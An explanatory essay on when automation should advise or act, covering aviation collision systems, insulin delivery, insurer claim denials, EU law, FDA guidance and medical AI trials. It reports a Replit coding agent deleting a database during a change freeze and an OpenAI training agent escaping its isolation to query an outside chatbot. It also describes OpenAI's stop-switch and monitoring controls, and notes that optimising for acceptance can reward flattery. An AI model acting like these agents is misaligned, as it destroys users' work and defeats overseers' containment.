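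There is a decent reason for this, even though it seems likely to encourage automation bias. In Europe, more than two-thirds of advisories come while the aircraft still have the separation that controllers must keep between them, so many look unnecessary to the crew. EUROCONTROL says that only data analysis after the event can show whether an advisory was needed. A pilot who looks out of the window may also have spotted the wrong aircraft.

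The collision over Überlingen in southern Germany shows the danger of one crew following TCAS while the other doesn't. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were on crossing paths at the same height. A controller in Zurich, who was covering two workstations alone, noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed that crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. They collided about 36 seconds after the first TCAS instructions, and all 71 people on board died.

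The aircraft collided because one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller. They would probably have passed safely if both crews had obeyed TCAS, and might have if the Boeing had stayed level while the Tupolev descended as the controller wanted. Germany's accident investigators found in 2004 that the international and company rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. Under the current international rules, the TCAS advisory clearly takes priority. EUROCONTROL warns that responding wrongly to an advisory can be riskier than having no TCAS, partly because it restricts what the other aircraft's system can do.

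Clear rules haven't made crews follow TCAS advisories reliably. IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a notice from the international federation of controllers, cites a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace, in which crews followed only 38% of advisories correctly and manoeuvred in the opposite direction in 34%. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* cites a lower EUROCONTROL figure for incorrect responses, more than 40% of cases. The figures may differ because of the method used. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, judged the same kind of radar data in two ways and corrected some results from earlier editions, but they too concluded that crews often don't fly advisories correctly.

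Pilots report fewer failures than the radar shows. In a survey of 3,800 pilots from 95 countries by EUROCONTROL and the airline association IATA, pilots reported not following 15% of advisories and doing the opposite of what was advised in 6%. The main reason for not following one, at 45%, was that the pilot had the other aircraft in sight. Many of these pilots were checking the advice against independent evidence, as a good reviewer does, but that was a mistake when they had only seconds to act and a real chance of looking at the wrong aircraft.

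On some aircraft, the autopilot now flies the manoeuvre. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *SPR for automatic responses to ACAS RAs*, from a European air traffic research programme, proposed linking TCAS to the autopilot because pilots often don't respond as the system's designers expected. Airbus gives the same reason for its version, adding that some crews respond too weakly and others too strongly. The autopilot follows the advisory if it is on; otherwise the pilot follows cues on the display. According to *Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability*, all A350s and A380s have the function, and about a third of A330s and of the A320 family had it by September 2021.

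Aviation News' *Enhancing flight safety during TCAS manoeuvres* explains that the crew can override the manoeuvre at any time, so the system acts subject to their veto. IFALPA's *Automatic Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* sets out the pilots' associations' requirements, including that pilots be able to fly the advisory by hand.

Letting the autopilot follow the advice saves little time. In a 2011 trial in Toulouse, the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Link autopilot with ACAS (Airborne Collision Avoidance System)* (2011) found that the automatic response took no more than four seconds, while a pilot who follows the rules takes no more than five. The larger benefit is that the autopilot moves the aircraft in the right direction, with the right force, nearly every time. Little oversight is lost, because under the rules pilots were already not supposed to judge the advice.

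### Avoiding the ground

Ground proximity systems compare an aircraft's path with a map of the terrain and give spoken warnings such as "pull up". Crews usually have longer to respond to these than to TCAS. The warnings have prevented many accidents, but they fail when the crew doesn't believe them. On 9 May 2012, a Sukhoi Superjet on a demonstration flight in Indonesia was heading for Mount Salak in cloud. The first warning came 38 seconds before impact. The captain thought the terrain database was faulty and switched the warnings off, and all 45 people on board died. Indonesian investigators found in a simulator that the crew could have avoided the mountain by responding within 24 seconds of the first warning.

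Those 24 seconds were enough time to act, and perhaps to make a quick check, but the crew were in cloud and could not check by looking for the mountain.

A hard turn can make a fighter pilot faint. The US Air Force began using the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, on its F-16s in 2014. The system continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a terrain map. If it predicts a collision, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 *g*, at almost the last moment when recovery is still possible. A conscious pilot can cancel the manoeuvre, but a pilot who has fainted can't, so the system then acts without a veto.

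In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a hard turn, and the F-16 dived at more than 600 knots. The instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. The unconscious student could not have responded to a spoken warning from the aircraft either, but its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled it out of the dive, and the student woke up during the climb. By the time the system's developers won the 2018 Collier Trophy, an American aviation award, they credited it with saving eight pilots and seven aircraft, and the total has risen since. Counting a save requires judging from flight recordings that the pilot would not have recovered, which is hard to dispute in cases like the Arizona one.

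The designers ranked three goals in this order: do no harm, do not get in the pilot's way, and avoid collisions. The system's purpose comes last because pilots switch off equipment that interferes with them, and fighter pilots often fly low deliberately. Waiting until the last moment reduces interference, because an alert pilot would nearly always have pulled up by then.

The same design wouldn't transfer easily to an airliner, which can't pull 5 *g* and would have to start its recovery much earlier. The crew might then still have a good reason to be where they are, and the system would interfere with many more safe flights. An airliner also has two pilots, who are unlikely to faint at the same time. Spoken warnings still make sense for airliners, even after the Mount Salak crash.

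### Insulin doses

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin from outside the body, and too much of it can make them unconscious. A dose calculator recommends an amount before a meal, and the person decides whether to inject it:

dose = carbohydrate ÷ carbohydrate covered by one unit + (glucose − target) ÷ drop in glucose from one unit − insulin still active

Suppose a meal contains 60 grams of carbohydrate and one unit of insulin covers 10 grams. Glucose is 180 milligrams per decilitre, the target is 120, and one unit lowers glucose by 30. If one unit from an earlier dose is still active, the calculator recommends 6 + 2 − 1 = 7 units. If the person types 160 grams by mistake, it recommends 17. Someone who usually takes about seven units has a good chance of noticing, and can take half a minute to think about it.

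The ABACUS trial (Ziegler, Cavan and colleagues, 2013) followed 218 people whose glucose was poorly controlled. Among those who used an insulin dose calculator, 56% achieved a clear reduction in their average glucose, compared with 34% of those who worked out doses themselves. But Huckvale, Adomaviciute and colleagues (2015), in *Smartphone apps for calculating insulin dose*, examined 46 apps and found that 67% risked recommending an inappropriate dose. Some used a formula that didn't match the one they stated, and others failed to update the dose when the user changed a number. The user's approval does little to excuse these faults, since most people use a calculator to avoid working out the dose themselves.

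Automated insulin delivery links a glucose sensor to a pump. In *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*, Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019) tested a type in which software adjusts the background insulin as new readings arrive, about every five minutes. All 168 participants had a sensor and a pump, but only some had the automatic control. The share of time that glucose stayed in the target range rose from 61% to 71% in the group with automatic control and stayed at 59% in the other group. The adjusted difference was 11 percentage points, or about 2.6 hours a day.

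No single adjustment is as urgent as a TCAS advisory, but a reading every five minutes means 288 possible decisions a day, and nobody can approve them while asleep. Automatic action can therefore be the better choice when decisions are too frequent for a person to review, even if each one allows several minutes.

Automatic control also depends on the pump delivering the dose that the software calculates. One trial participant with automatic control developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin, after a problem with the pump's delivery.

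The user still enters the carbohydrate in each meal, so the same device both advises and acts. It advises on the large, occasional doses, for which the user has information the sensor doesn't provide, and gives the small, frequent ones on its own.

### When automatic action is safer, and what it needs

A common rule is to give AI less authority as the stakes rise. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, would let AI decide alone in low-risk work such as basic customer support, propose decisions under supervision where the risk is moderate, and only support people where it is high. That works reasonably well for surgery or a loan, but not for Auto GCAS, where a pilot's life is at stake and waiting for a person to act can be fatal. The rule leaves out how long the person has and whether they can do anything useful in that time.

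Suppose a system's warnings are right in 99 cases out of 100, and people under pressure act properly on 60% of the correct ones. Even if they always reject the wrong warning, advice fails in about 40 cases, compared with one if the system acts automatically.

That comparison covers only situations in which most warnings are justified. An automatic system also runs during every ordinary flight, when no action is needed. If a real emergency occurs once in 100,000 flights and the system misfires once in 10,000, it will act wrongly ten times for every emergency. Whether it is still worth having depends on how much harm a misfire does, so such systems need tested limits on when and how strongly they can act.

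The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic function that pushed the nose down when one sensor indicated that the aircraft was close to a stall. Pilots could counter it, which in principle gave them a veto, but Boeing wrongly assumed that they would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. According to a US House committee's 2020 report, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator, with a result the pilot called catastrophic. The function could also activate again after the crew had corrected it. Two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people.

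Limits are easiest to test when the part of the system that acts is simple. For heating and cooling buildings, Neubauer and colleagues favour using language models to interpret manuals and sensor data while conventional controllers handle fast adjustments. They cite a study in which a multi-agent system's recommendations changed from one run to the next. Whatever the language model proposes, an engineer can set a fixed temperature range for the controller and test that limit fully.

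A system that acts also needs a safe fallback. An insulin pump that loses its sensor can return to the rate the user had before. An aircraft can't stop in flight, so its fallback has to be another way of flying, and the crew need enough time and practice to take over.

Reversibility affects how often somebody has to check. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, recommend checks before any action that nobody can undo, and give the example of a coding agent from the company Replit that deleted a working database during a period when no changes were allowed. They also calculate how many steps a system can take between checks. If each step is right with probability p, given that the earlier ones were, and the whole stretch must be right with probability τ, then:

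longest stretch = ln τ ÷ ln p, rounded down

If each step has a 95% chance of being correct (p) and an organisation accepts a 50% chance of an error-free stretch (τ), it can allow 13 steps. If it wants a 90% chance, it can allow only two, or ten if p rises to 99%.

More checks aren't always better in this model. For a task of 100 steps, one final check that corrects 99% of faulty results leaves at most a 1% risk of a faulty result. With eight checks of the same quality along the way, the risk that at least one lets an error through is up to 3.8%, though a later check may still correct it. A single check at the end looks sufficient for a report that nobody will read until it is finished, but it would not have helped the owners of the Replit database.

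The last requirement is a way to stop the system quickly. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes how the company contains its most advanced models from training to release. During research, a central system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The output also stops if the central system goes down, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. This is a sensible fallback for a model that nobody depends on from minute to minute.

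Whether 35 seconds is fast depends on the task and on how many copies are running. The longest typical TCAS warning is also 35 seconds. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, mentions a research project in which OpenAI ran 10,000 agents together. In 35 seconds, 10,000 agents do about 97 hours of work combined.

The 35 seconds also start only after a person or program decides to stop the job. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training got around its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the job stopped only after two and a half hours. If most of that time was spent working out what had happened, a faster switch would have saved little time. OpenAI now stops a job automatically when its monitors detect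 that a model has reached the internet, which removes the human decision, the slowest step.

### When advice becomes the decision

Organisations can also remove the human decision without meaning to, or without admitting it. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), an investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, reported that the American health insurer used software called PxDx to check some claims and flag those where the treatment and diagnosis didn't match its list. A company doctor then signed the denials, often in batches. Internal records showed that the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

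That adds up to about 100 hours of doctors' time for all 300,000. At a normal speed, 1.2 seconds is enough to read five words. One former Cigna doctor told the reporters, "We literally click and submit."

Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was a simple code-matching tool with no AI, and that it sped up payment for routine procedures. It added that the review came after treatment, so it didn't deny anyone care. These are fair points about the technology and the medical risk, but they don't address the complaint about oversight. A patient who has already been treated may still get the bill, and a signature after 1.2 seconds adds no judgement to the software's result.

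The remaining check on errors at Cigna was an appeal. The reporters found that the company estimated about 5% of patients would appeal. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of the denials were wrong. That would be 30,000 patients, and if 5% of them appealed and all won, 28,500 wrong denials would stand.

European data protection law already addresses part of this problem. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts. After a bank refused one woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of the method but kept the weighting secret. It argued that the bank made the decisions and SCHUFA did not.

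In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice rejected this argument. It ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank or another third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court had reported that a low score led to a refusal in almost every case. The judges also thought the opposite ruling would leave a gap in the law, because the agency would not have to explain the score, and the bank making the formal decision would not know how it worked.

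Under the ruling, a supplier can't make its product advisory just by calling it advice, because the classification depends partly on what customers do with it. The Court didn't say how heavily customers must rely on a product before it stops counting as advice. A high acceptance rate is ambiguous evidence, since people should usually accept advice that is usually right. A better test would be whether the bank ever has a reason, and a realistic opportunity, to lend to somebody with a low score.

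Article 14 of the EU AI Act approaches the matter from the design side. It requires developers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, with measures that suit the risk, the context and the system's degree of autonomy. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong
- stay aware of automation bias
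- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse it
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, two qualified people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 26 of the EU AI Act also requires anyone who uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

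The Act originally set August 2026 as the date Article 14 would start to apply to listed uses such as credit scoring and hiring. In May 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone that date to 2 December 2027 for those uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Civil aircraft fall under aviation law instead, and an ordinary help desk is usually not high-risk.

Article 14 covers advice as well as action, but it sets no minimum review time. A system with a clear display, a warning about automation bias and a working "reject" button could meet much of its requirements and still leave the user 1.2 seconds per case. The Article 26 duty comes closer to addressing this problem, but it also lets the organisation decide the workload.

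Advice can also turn into action through a new feature. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) studies AI that supports military commanders, which it distinguishes from AI that physically controls weapons. In some early demonstrations of products based on language models, the same chat window that analysed intelligence and suggested plans could also send commands directly to an uncrewed vehicle. The user would experience this as one more request, but for oversight purposes the feature creates a different system, one that can act, and somebody should have to approve that change.

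### Is AI safer if it only advises?

This question has a longer history in the debate about very capable AI. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that people worried about dangerous AI had overlooked the obvious option of building tools instead of agents. An *agent* works out which action would best achieve a goal and carries it out, while a *tool* does the same calculation but shows the result to a person, along with the likely consequences and some alternatives. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which finds a route but doesn't drive the car. If the route is absurd, the driver can ignore it, and the software has no goal that would lead it to resist.

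The argument depends on the driver being able to recognise a bad route, which is easy on a map. A harmful step in a plan for a new drug or a national budget may be harder to recognise. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute Karnofsky was criticising, replied in *Reply to Holden on "Tool AI"* (2012) that a useful summary of a complicated plan has to mention the consequences people would care about. To choose them, the system needs a good model of what people care about, and building one is much of the problem that the tool was supposed to avoid.

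Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) accepts that tool AIs might be safer but argues that they will lose to agents anyway, for two reasons. First, a person who has to approve each step slows the system down and has to be paid, so a company that lets its AI act will outcompete one that doesn't, most clearly in fast markets such as share trading. Second, a system that can choose which data to collect, which experiment to run or which calculation to do next will learn more and give better answers than one that waits for instructions. On this view, even somebody who wants only good advice has a reason to build an agent.

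Branwen has been largely right about what companies build. OpenAI's employees use a coding agent that can access the company's own systems, and 日本時事新聞 reports that staff must normally run it with an automatic reviewer, which hands risky operations back to the user. This is a compromise between the two positions. The agent does routine steps alone and a person approves the dangerous ones, but the arrangement relies on the automatic reviewer to recognise danger. Systems that recommend and leave the decision to people are also used at very large scale. Li and colleagues cite Google's statement that AI generates 75% of its new code and engineers approve it. With that much code to read, engineers are under constant pressure to approve it without a careful review.

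Competitive pressure to use agents is not evidence that they are safe. That pressure is weaker where law or liability penalises mistakes, and where review takes little time compared with the rest of the job. A family doctor with a week before the appointment gains almost nothing from software that prescribes on its own.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, has revived the idea of AI without goals of its own. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would aim to explain the world. One part would generate theories that could explain the available data, and the other would weigh those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the system.

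The proposal partly answers Branwen, because companies could keep the agents they build and use the Scientist AI as a guard. Before an agent acted, the guard would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm and block it if that probability was too high. But the guard would have to predict consequences about as well as the agent, and fast enough to keep up with it. A system that answers questions also becomes part of an agent once somebody writes a short program that repeatedly asks it what to do next and carries out the answer. Bengio and colleagues recognise this risk, and no design of the model alone can remove it.

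Even a system that isn't connected to any other can steer people. It can leave an option off its list or put one at the top, where it gets the most attention. If it drafts a reply that offers a refund, the refund becomes the easy choice. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant set up to favour one side. Their texts leaned towards that side, and so did the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

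This can happen without anyone intending it. If a company trains its system on how often people accept its suggestions, the training rewards whatever gets them accepted, which may be accuracy, but may also be a confident tone or a flattering explanation. A prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts. If software predicts that a patient will not survive and doctors withdraw treatment because of it, the death goes into the records as a correct prediction, and the next version may be trained on those records.

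## Medicine: diagnosis and treatment advice

Doctors may find out only months later, or never, whether a recommendation was right. A patient with the wrong diagnosis may recover anyway or go to a different hospital. A hospital therefore can't rely on patients' outcomes to reveal bad advice from its software, and has to catch errors before anyone acts on them.

Medical reviewers are well placed to do this. They have years of training, and they can often order a test that produces evidence the software never had. Suppose software suggests a diagnosis that is right in 80% of similar cases. The doctor orders a test that is positive for 90% of people with the condition and 5% of people without it. After a positive result:

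chance that the diagnosis is right = (0.80 × 0.90) ÷ (0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.05) ≈ 99%

After a negative result, the chance falls to 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.19), or about 30%. The doctor doesn't have to find the flaw in the software's reasoning, because the test exposes most wrong diagnoses.

The result has to arrive in time, though. A family doctor investigating tiredness can wait a week for it, while a stroke team has minutes. The same doctor can therefore check the software's advice well in the first case but hardly at all in the second.

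### When advice counts as a medical device

American regulators use this difference to decide which software they oversee. In 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) dated 29 January 2026, explains how the agency interprets that exemption. The guidance isn't binding, but developers can use it to judge whether the agency is likely to treat their product as a device.

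Software is exempt only if it meets all four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests or sensors, or patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, a single test result or a published guideline.
3. It supports a health professional with recommendations and does not replace or direct their judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

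Software can meet the first criterion if it analyzes a radiologist's written report, but not if it analyzes the scan itself. To meet the fourth, the FDA recommends that developers explain who the software is for, what data it needs, how they built and tested it, and what is missing from the patient's record. In one of the agency's examples, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram counts as a device even though it was trained on 100,000 cases, partly because the doctor can't see which facts about the patient influenced the suggestions.

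The third criterion normally calls for a list of options, because a single specific answer can amount to an instruction. But the FDA now does not intend to enforce its device rules against software that gives a single option, if only that option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other requirements. The software may, for example, recommend one antibiotic, or one diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable. This is sensible, since adding poor options wouldn't make anyone safer. But a doctor who sees only one diagnosis isn't reminded of those the software ruled out, which may include the right one.

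Several of the FDA's examples pair software that qualifies for this exception with a similar product that remains a regulated device:

| Qualifies for the exception | Remains a regulated device |
|---|---|
| Predicts the risk of future cardiovascular events | Predicts the risk of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours |
| Suggests a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Suggests a care pathway for acute back pain after an injury |
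| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery or the hospital stay from near real-time measurements, so that staff can respond at once |

The software in the cardiovascular pair differs only in the period it predicts. Under the fourth criterion, the FDA excludes software for critical, time-sensitive decisions because a clinician is "unlikely to have sufficient time" to review the basis of the recommendation. The agency adds that automation bias increases in urgent situations.

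The FDA never defines "time-critical", and its examples don't make the boundary clear. Software that uses daily readings to predict whether a heart-failure patient will need hospital care counts as time-critical, but software that uses daily blood results to suggest fluids for a patient already in hospital does not. A company whose software predicts heart attacks over the next 30 days has to guess whether its product counts. A better test would be whether a typical clinician could read the advice, check it against other evidence and still act in time.

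Lawyers disagree about how much the 2026 guidance relaxed the rules. The 2022 version also treated time-critical use as a reason to fail the third criterion, and the National Law Review notes that the FDA has removed that reason. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* argues that the change allows more uses without device regulation, while Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) sees no fundamental deregulatory shift. Covington has the better argument for urgent software, which must meet all four criteria and still fails the fourth.

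The law firm Frier Levitt points out that the guidance doesn't directly address medical chatbots or documentation assistants. Software that gives recommendations to patients, including the insulin dose calculators described earlier, meets the definition of a device.

### Grading the risk

Once regulators classify software as a device, they must still decide how strictly to oversee it. The FDA refers developers to *Software as a Medical Device* (2014), a risk framework from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators. The framework grades software from I (lowest risk) to IV (highest), based on the role of its output in medical decisions and the seriousness of the patient's condition.

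| Patient's condition | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives care | Output informs care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Not serious | II | I | I |

Software "drives" care if it guides the next test or treatment, as triage software does. It "informs" care if nobody will act on the output soon. The first column, "treat or diagnose", covers outputs that lead to immediate or near-term action, even if a doctor takes that action. An advisory system can therefore belong in category IV, as does the IMDRF's example of software that distinguishes a blocked artery from a bleed in an acute stroke.

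The matrix is useful because a human decision doesn't automatically lower the grade. But it combines urgency with seriousness and doesn't separately account for the time available for review. Advice on treating an aggressive cancer and advice on treating a stroke could both fall into category IV, although the cancer team may have days to check it. The software's column also depends on the purpose the manufacturer states, and busy doctors may treat software sold to "inform" them as if it made the diagnosis.

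### An AI that takes the history

A hospital can create time for review by separating the conversation with the patient from the medical advice. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, describe a Google system called g-AMIE that works this way. (AMIE stands for Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer, and the g for "guardrailed".) It handles a case in six steps:

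1. The AI chats with the patient by text and asks about symptoms, past illnesses, medicines and family history.
2. It forms a provisional list of diagnoses, which it keeps from the patient, and asks further questions to tell them apart.
3. Throughout the chat, a second AI agent checks every message for individual medical advice before the patient sees it. If it finds any, it rewrites the message, up to three times.
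4. The AI summarises the conversation, lets the patient correct it and explains that a physician will receive the transcript.
5. It writes a note containing the patient's account, any measured findings, the likely diagnoses and a plan. It also drafts a message to the patient.
6. A physician reads the note and transcript, edits them, and either authorises the message or arranges to follow up with the patient directly.

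This is approval before effect, but the physician doesn't have to watch the conversation live and can review the case later.

Vedadi and colleagues tested g-AMIE on 60 invented cases. Actors played each patient three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career doctor, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the clinicians had to take a history without giving advice and then write a note. Twenty experienced physicians reviewed the notes without knowing whether a person or the AI had written them, and 19 others rated the results.

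| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations without individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewer accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |

An AI grader scored the diagnoses in the second row, but physicians also rated g-AMIE's diagnoses higher. Both sets of plans were much weaker than the diagnoses. g-AMIE's plans covered 38.5% of the recommended next steps, and the clinicians' covered about a third.

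In one consultation in ten, g-AMIE gave the patient individual advice despite the second agent's checks. No physician had seen the advice beforehand, so a hospital using such a system would have to count each instance as an autonomous action.

The reviewing physicians' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in only 4 of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13. Their edits to the clinicians' notes helped more often, improving the diagnoses in 10 to 12 cases per group. This fits Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that people tend to worsen the results of a system that outperforms them. The edits did less harm to the plans, to which reviewers often added an instruction to seek more urgent care. Independent physicians approved of the reviewer's decision in only half of the g-AMIE cases. When they disapproved, it was mostly because they thought the reviewer hadn't edited the note properly.

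Reviewing a case took a physician about 40% less time than a full text consultation had in an earlier study, though the figure is rough because it compares separate studies. Reviewing g-AMIE's notes took slightly longer than reviewing the clinicians', probably because the AI wrote more. Reviewers often shortened its notes by removing the reasons for its diagnoses, although those reasons may help the next doctor notice a mistake.

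Actors played the patients over text chat, so nobody could physically examine them, and the results don't show how real patients would fare. The clinicians were also working under an unfamiliar rule, so the comparison probably understates their ability. The system used Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Google has long since released better models.

Reviewing cases later also makes patients wait. That does no harm to somebody with a mild rash, but a patient who reports chest pain can't wait until a physician reaches their case. A system like this needs a way to send urgent cases to a person at once.

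### Advice in working clinics

Penda Health in Kenya uses AI advice in everyday care. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and usually works without a doctor present. Its AI Consult tool reads the officer's notes during the visit and shows a green light if it finds no problem, yellow for a minor concern and red for a critical one. An earlier version gave advice only when officers requested it, and *How Penda Health Leverages AI to Enhance Clinical Safety* (Thitu, 2025) reports that few did because it interrupted their work.

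AI Consult reverses the usual order by having the officer form a view before the AI checks it. Michigan Public (2026) describes a visit at which the tool prompted an officer named Njeri to listen to an infant's chest. Njeri heard a sign of a heart defect, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis. Njeri said that on any other day the child "would have just gone home". The advice was useful in this case because it led the officer to find new evidence.

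The first large study covered about 40,000 visits to Kenyan clinics and found that the AI tool cut diagnostic errors by 16% (Citizen Digital, *AI tool cuts diagnostic errors by 16% in Kenyan clinics, study finds*). In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), Robert Korom and colleagues estimated that the tool would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year at Penda and treatment errors in 29,000. These estimates came from doctors' ratings of the patients' records, so they don't show how many patients recovered sooner.

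*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then measured patient outcomes in a randomised trial. The trial assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o. Researchers telephoned patients after 3 and 14 days and counted treatment failures, such as returning with the same symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care or being harmed by a missed diagnosis.

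Treatment failed for 2.2% of 4,693 patients in the AI group and 2.0% of 4,654 in the other group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Per 1,000 patients, that means between 13 fewer failures and one more. The trial had enough patients to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, but not a smaller benefit. Detecting a modest change in deaths and hospital admissions would have required more than 100,000 patients.

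The AI group did keep better records. When experts reviewed 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating for diagnoses and treatment plans were more than 70% higher in the AI group. Outcomes can be similar despite better decisions, because most patients in primary care recover within two weeks even if the treatment isn't ideal. Okumu (2026), in *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*, notes that two studies of the tool reached different results. A hospital may miss a real improvement if it measures only patient outcomes, or overestimate the improvement if it measures only records.

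Agweyu and colleagues also asked experts to examine 1,000 red alerts. The experts rated the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of cases, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the officer's choice unjustified in 71.6%.

The main danger in the laboratory experiments on automation bias was that people followed wrong advice, but officers at Penda more often failed to make full use of good advice. This is perhaps partly because following a red alert often takes extra work, such as another test or a new prescription. The median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so officers don't seem to have spent much longer on patients when the tool raised a concern. The officers had also met the patient, while the experts had only the record, so some disagreements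 may reflect facts that nobody wrote down.

The AI cost about four US cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. But the tool may have had less to improve at Penda than elsewhere, because Penda is a private, urban network that already audits its care closely. The trial also excluded patients who needed emergency treatment, so it tested advice only where officers had some time to consider it.

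### Doctors using language models

Experiments with written cases also suggest that good advice often goes unused. In *Large language model influence on diagnostic reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 American doctors to use either GPT-4 and their usual references or the references alone. Doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

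In a second trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), Goh and colleagues asked 92 doctors to decide how to manage a patient's care. This time, doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it and did about as well as the model alone, but they spent two minutes longer on each case. The improvement may have come from the advice, the extra time or both.

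Current systems do far better than GPT-4 did. Microsoft's MAI-DxO uses several AI "doctors" that propose diagnoses, request tests and question one another before settling on an answer. King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, reported that it solved up to 85% of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A full study appeared in *Science* on 22 October 2026, alongside Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives its main results:

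| Simulated cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 complex journal cases | 83% | 36% with references, 22% without |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

MAI-DxO starts with limited information and chooses questions and tests, as a doctor would. A version designed to limit costs reached 81% accuracy on the complex cases, at less than half the estimated cost of comparison systems. The physicians were generalists who worked alone. 박 (2026), in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, cites an objection from the news site TechCrunch that specialists or teams would normally handle cases this hard.

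These results show that the AI is very good at diagnosis in simulations, but no doctor reviewed its advice. MAI-DxO was wrong on 17% of the complex cases. By the formula for final error, a reviewer who rejects a share f of its right answers has to catch more than 0.83f ÷ 0.17, or about 4.9f, of its wrong ones to reduce the final error. A doctor who rejects 10% of the right answers would have to catch about 49% of the wrong ones, which could be difficult for someone who solves only 36% of such cases with references. Ordering a test would often be better than replacing the AI's answer with a guess.

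Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO on real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients will talk to the system, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. To test physicians' review of its advice as well, researchers would have to show some of the physicians that advice and record what they changed.

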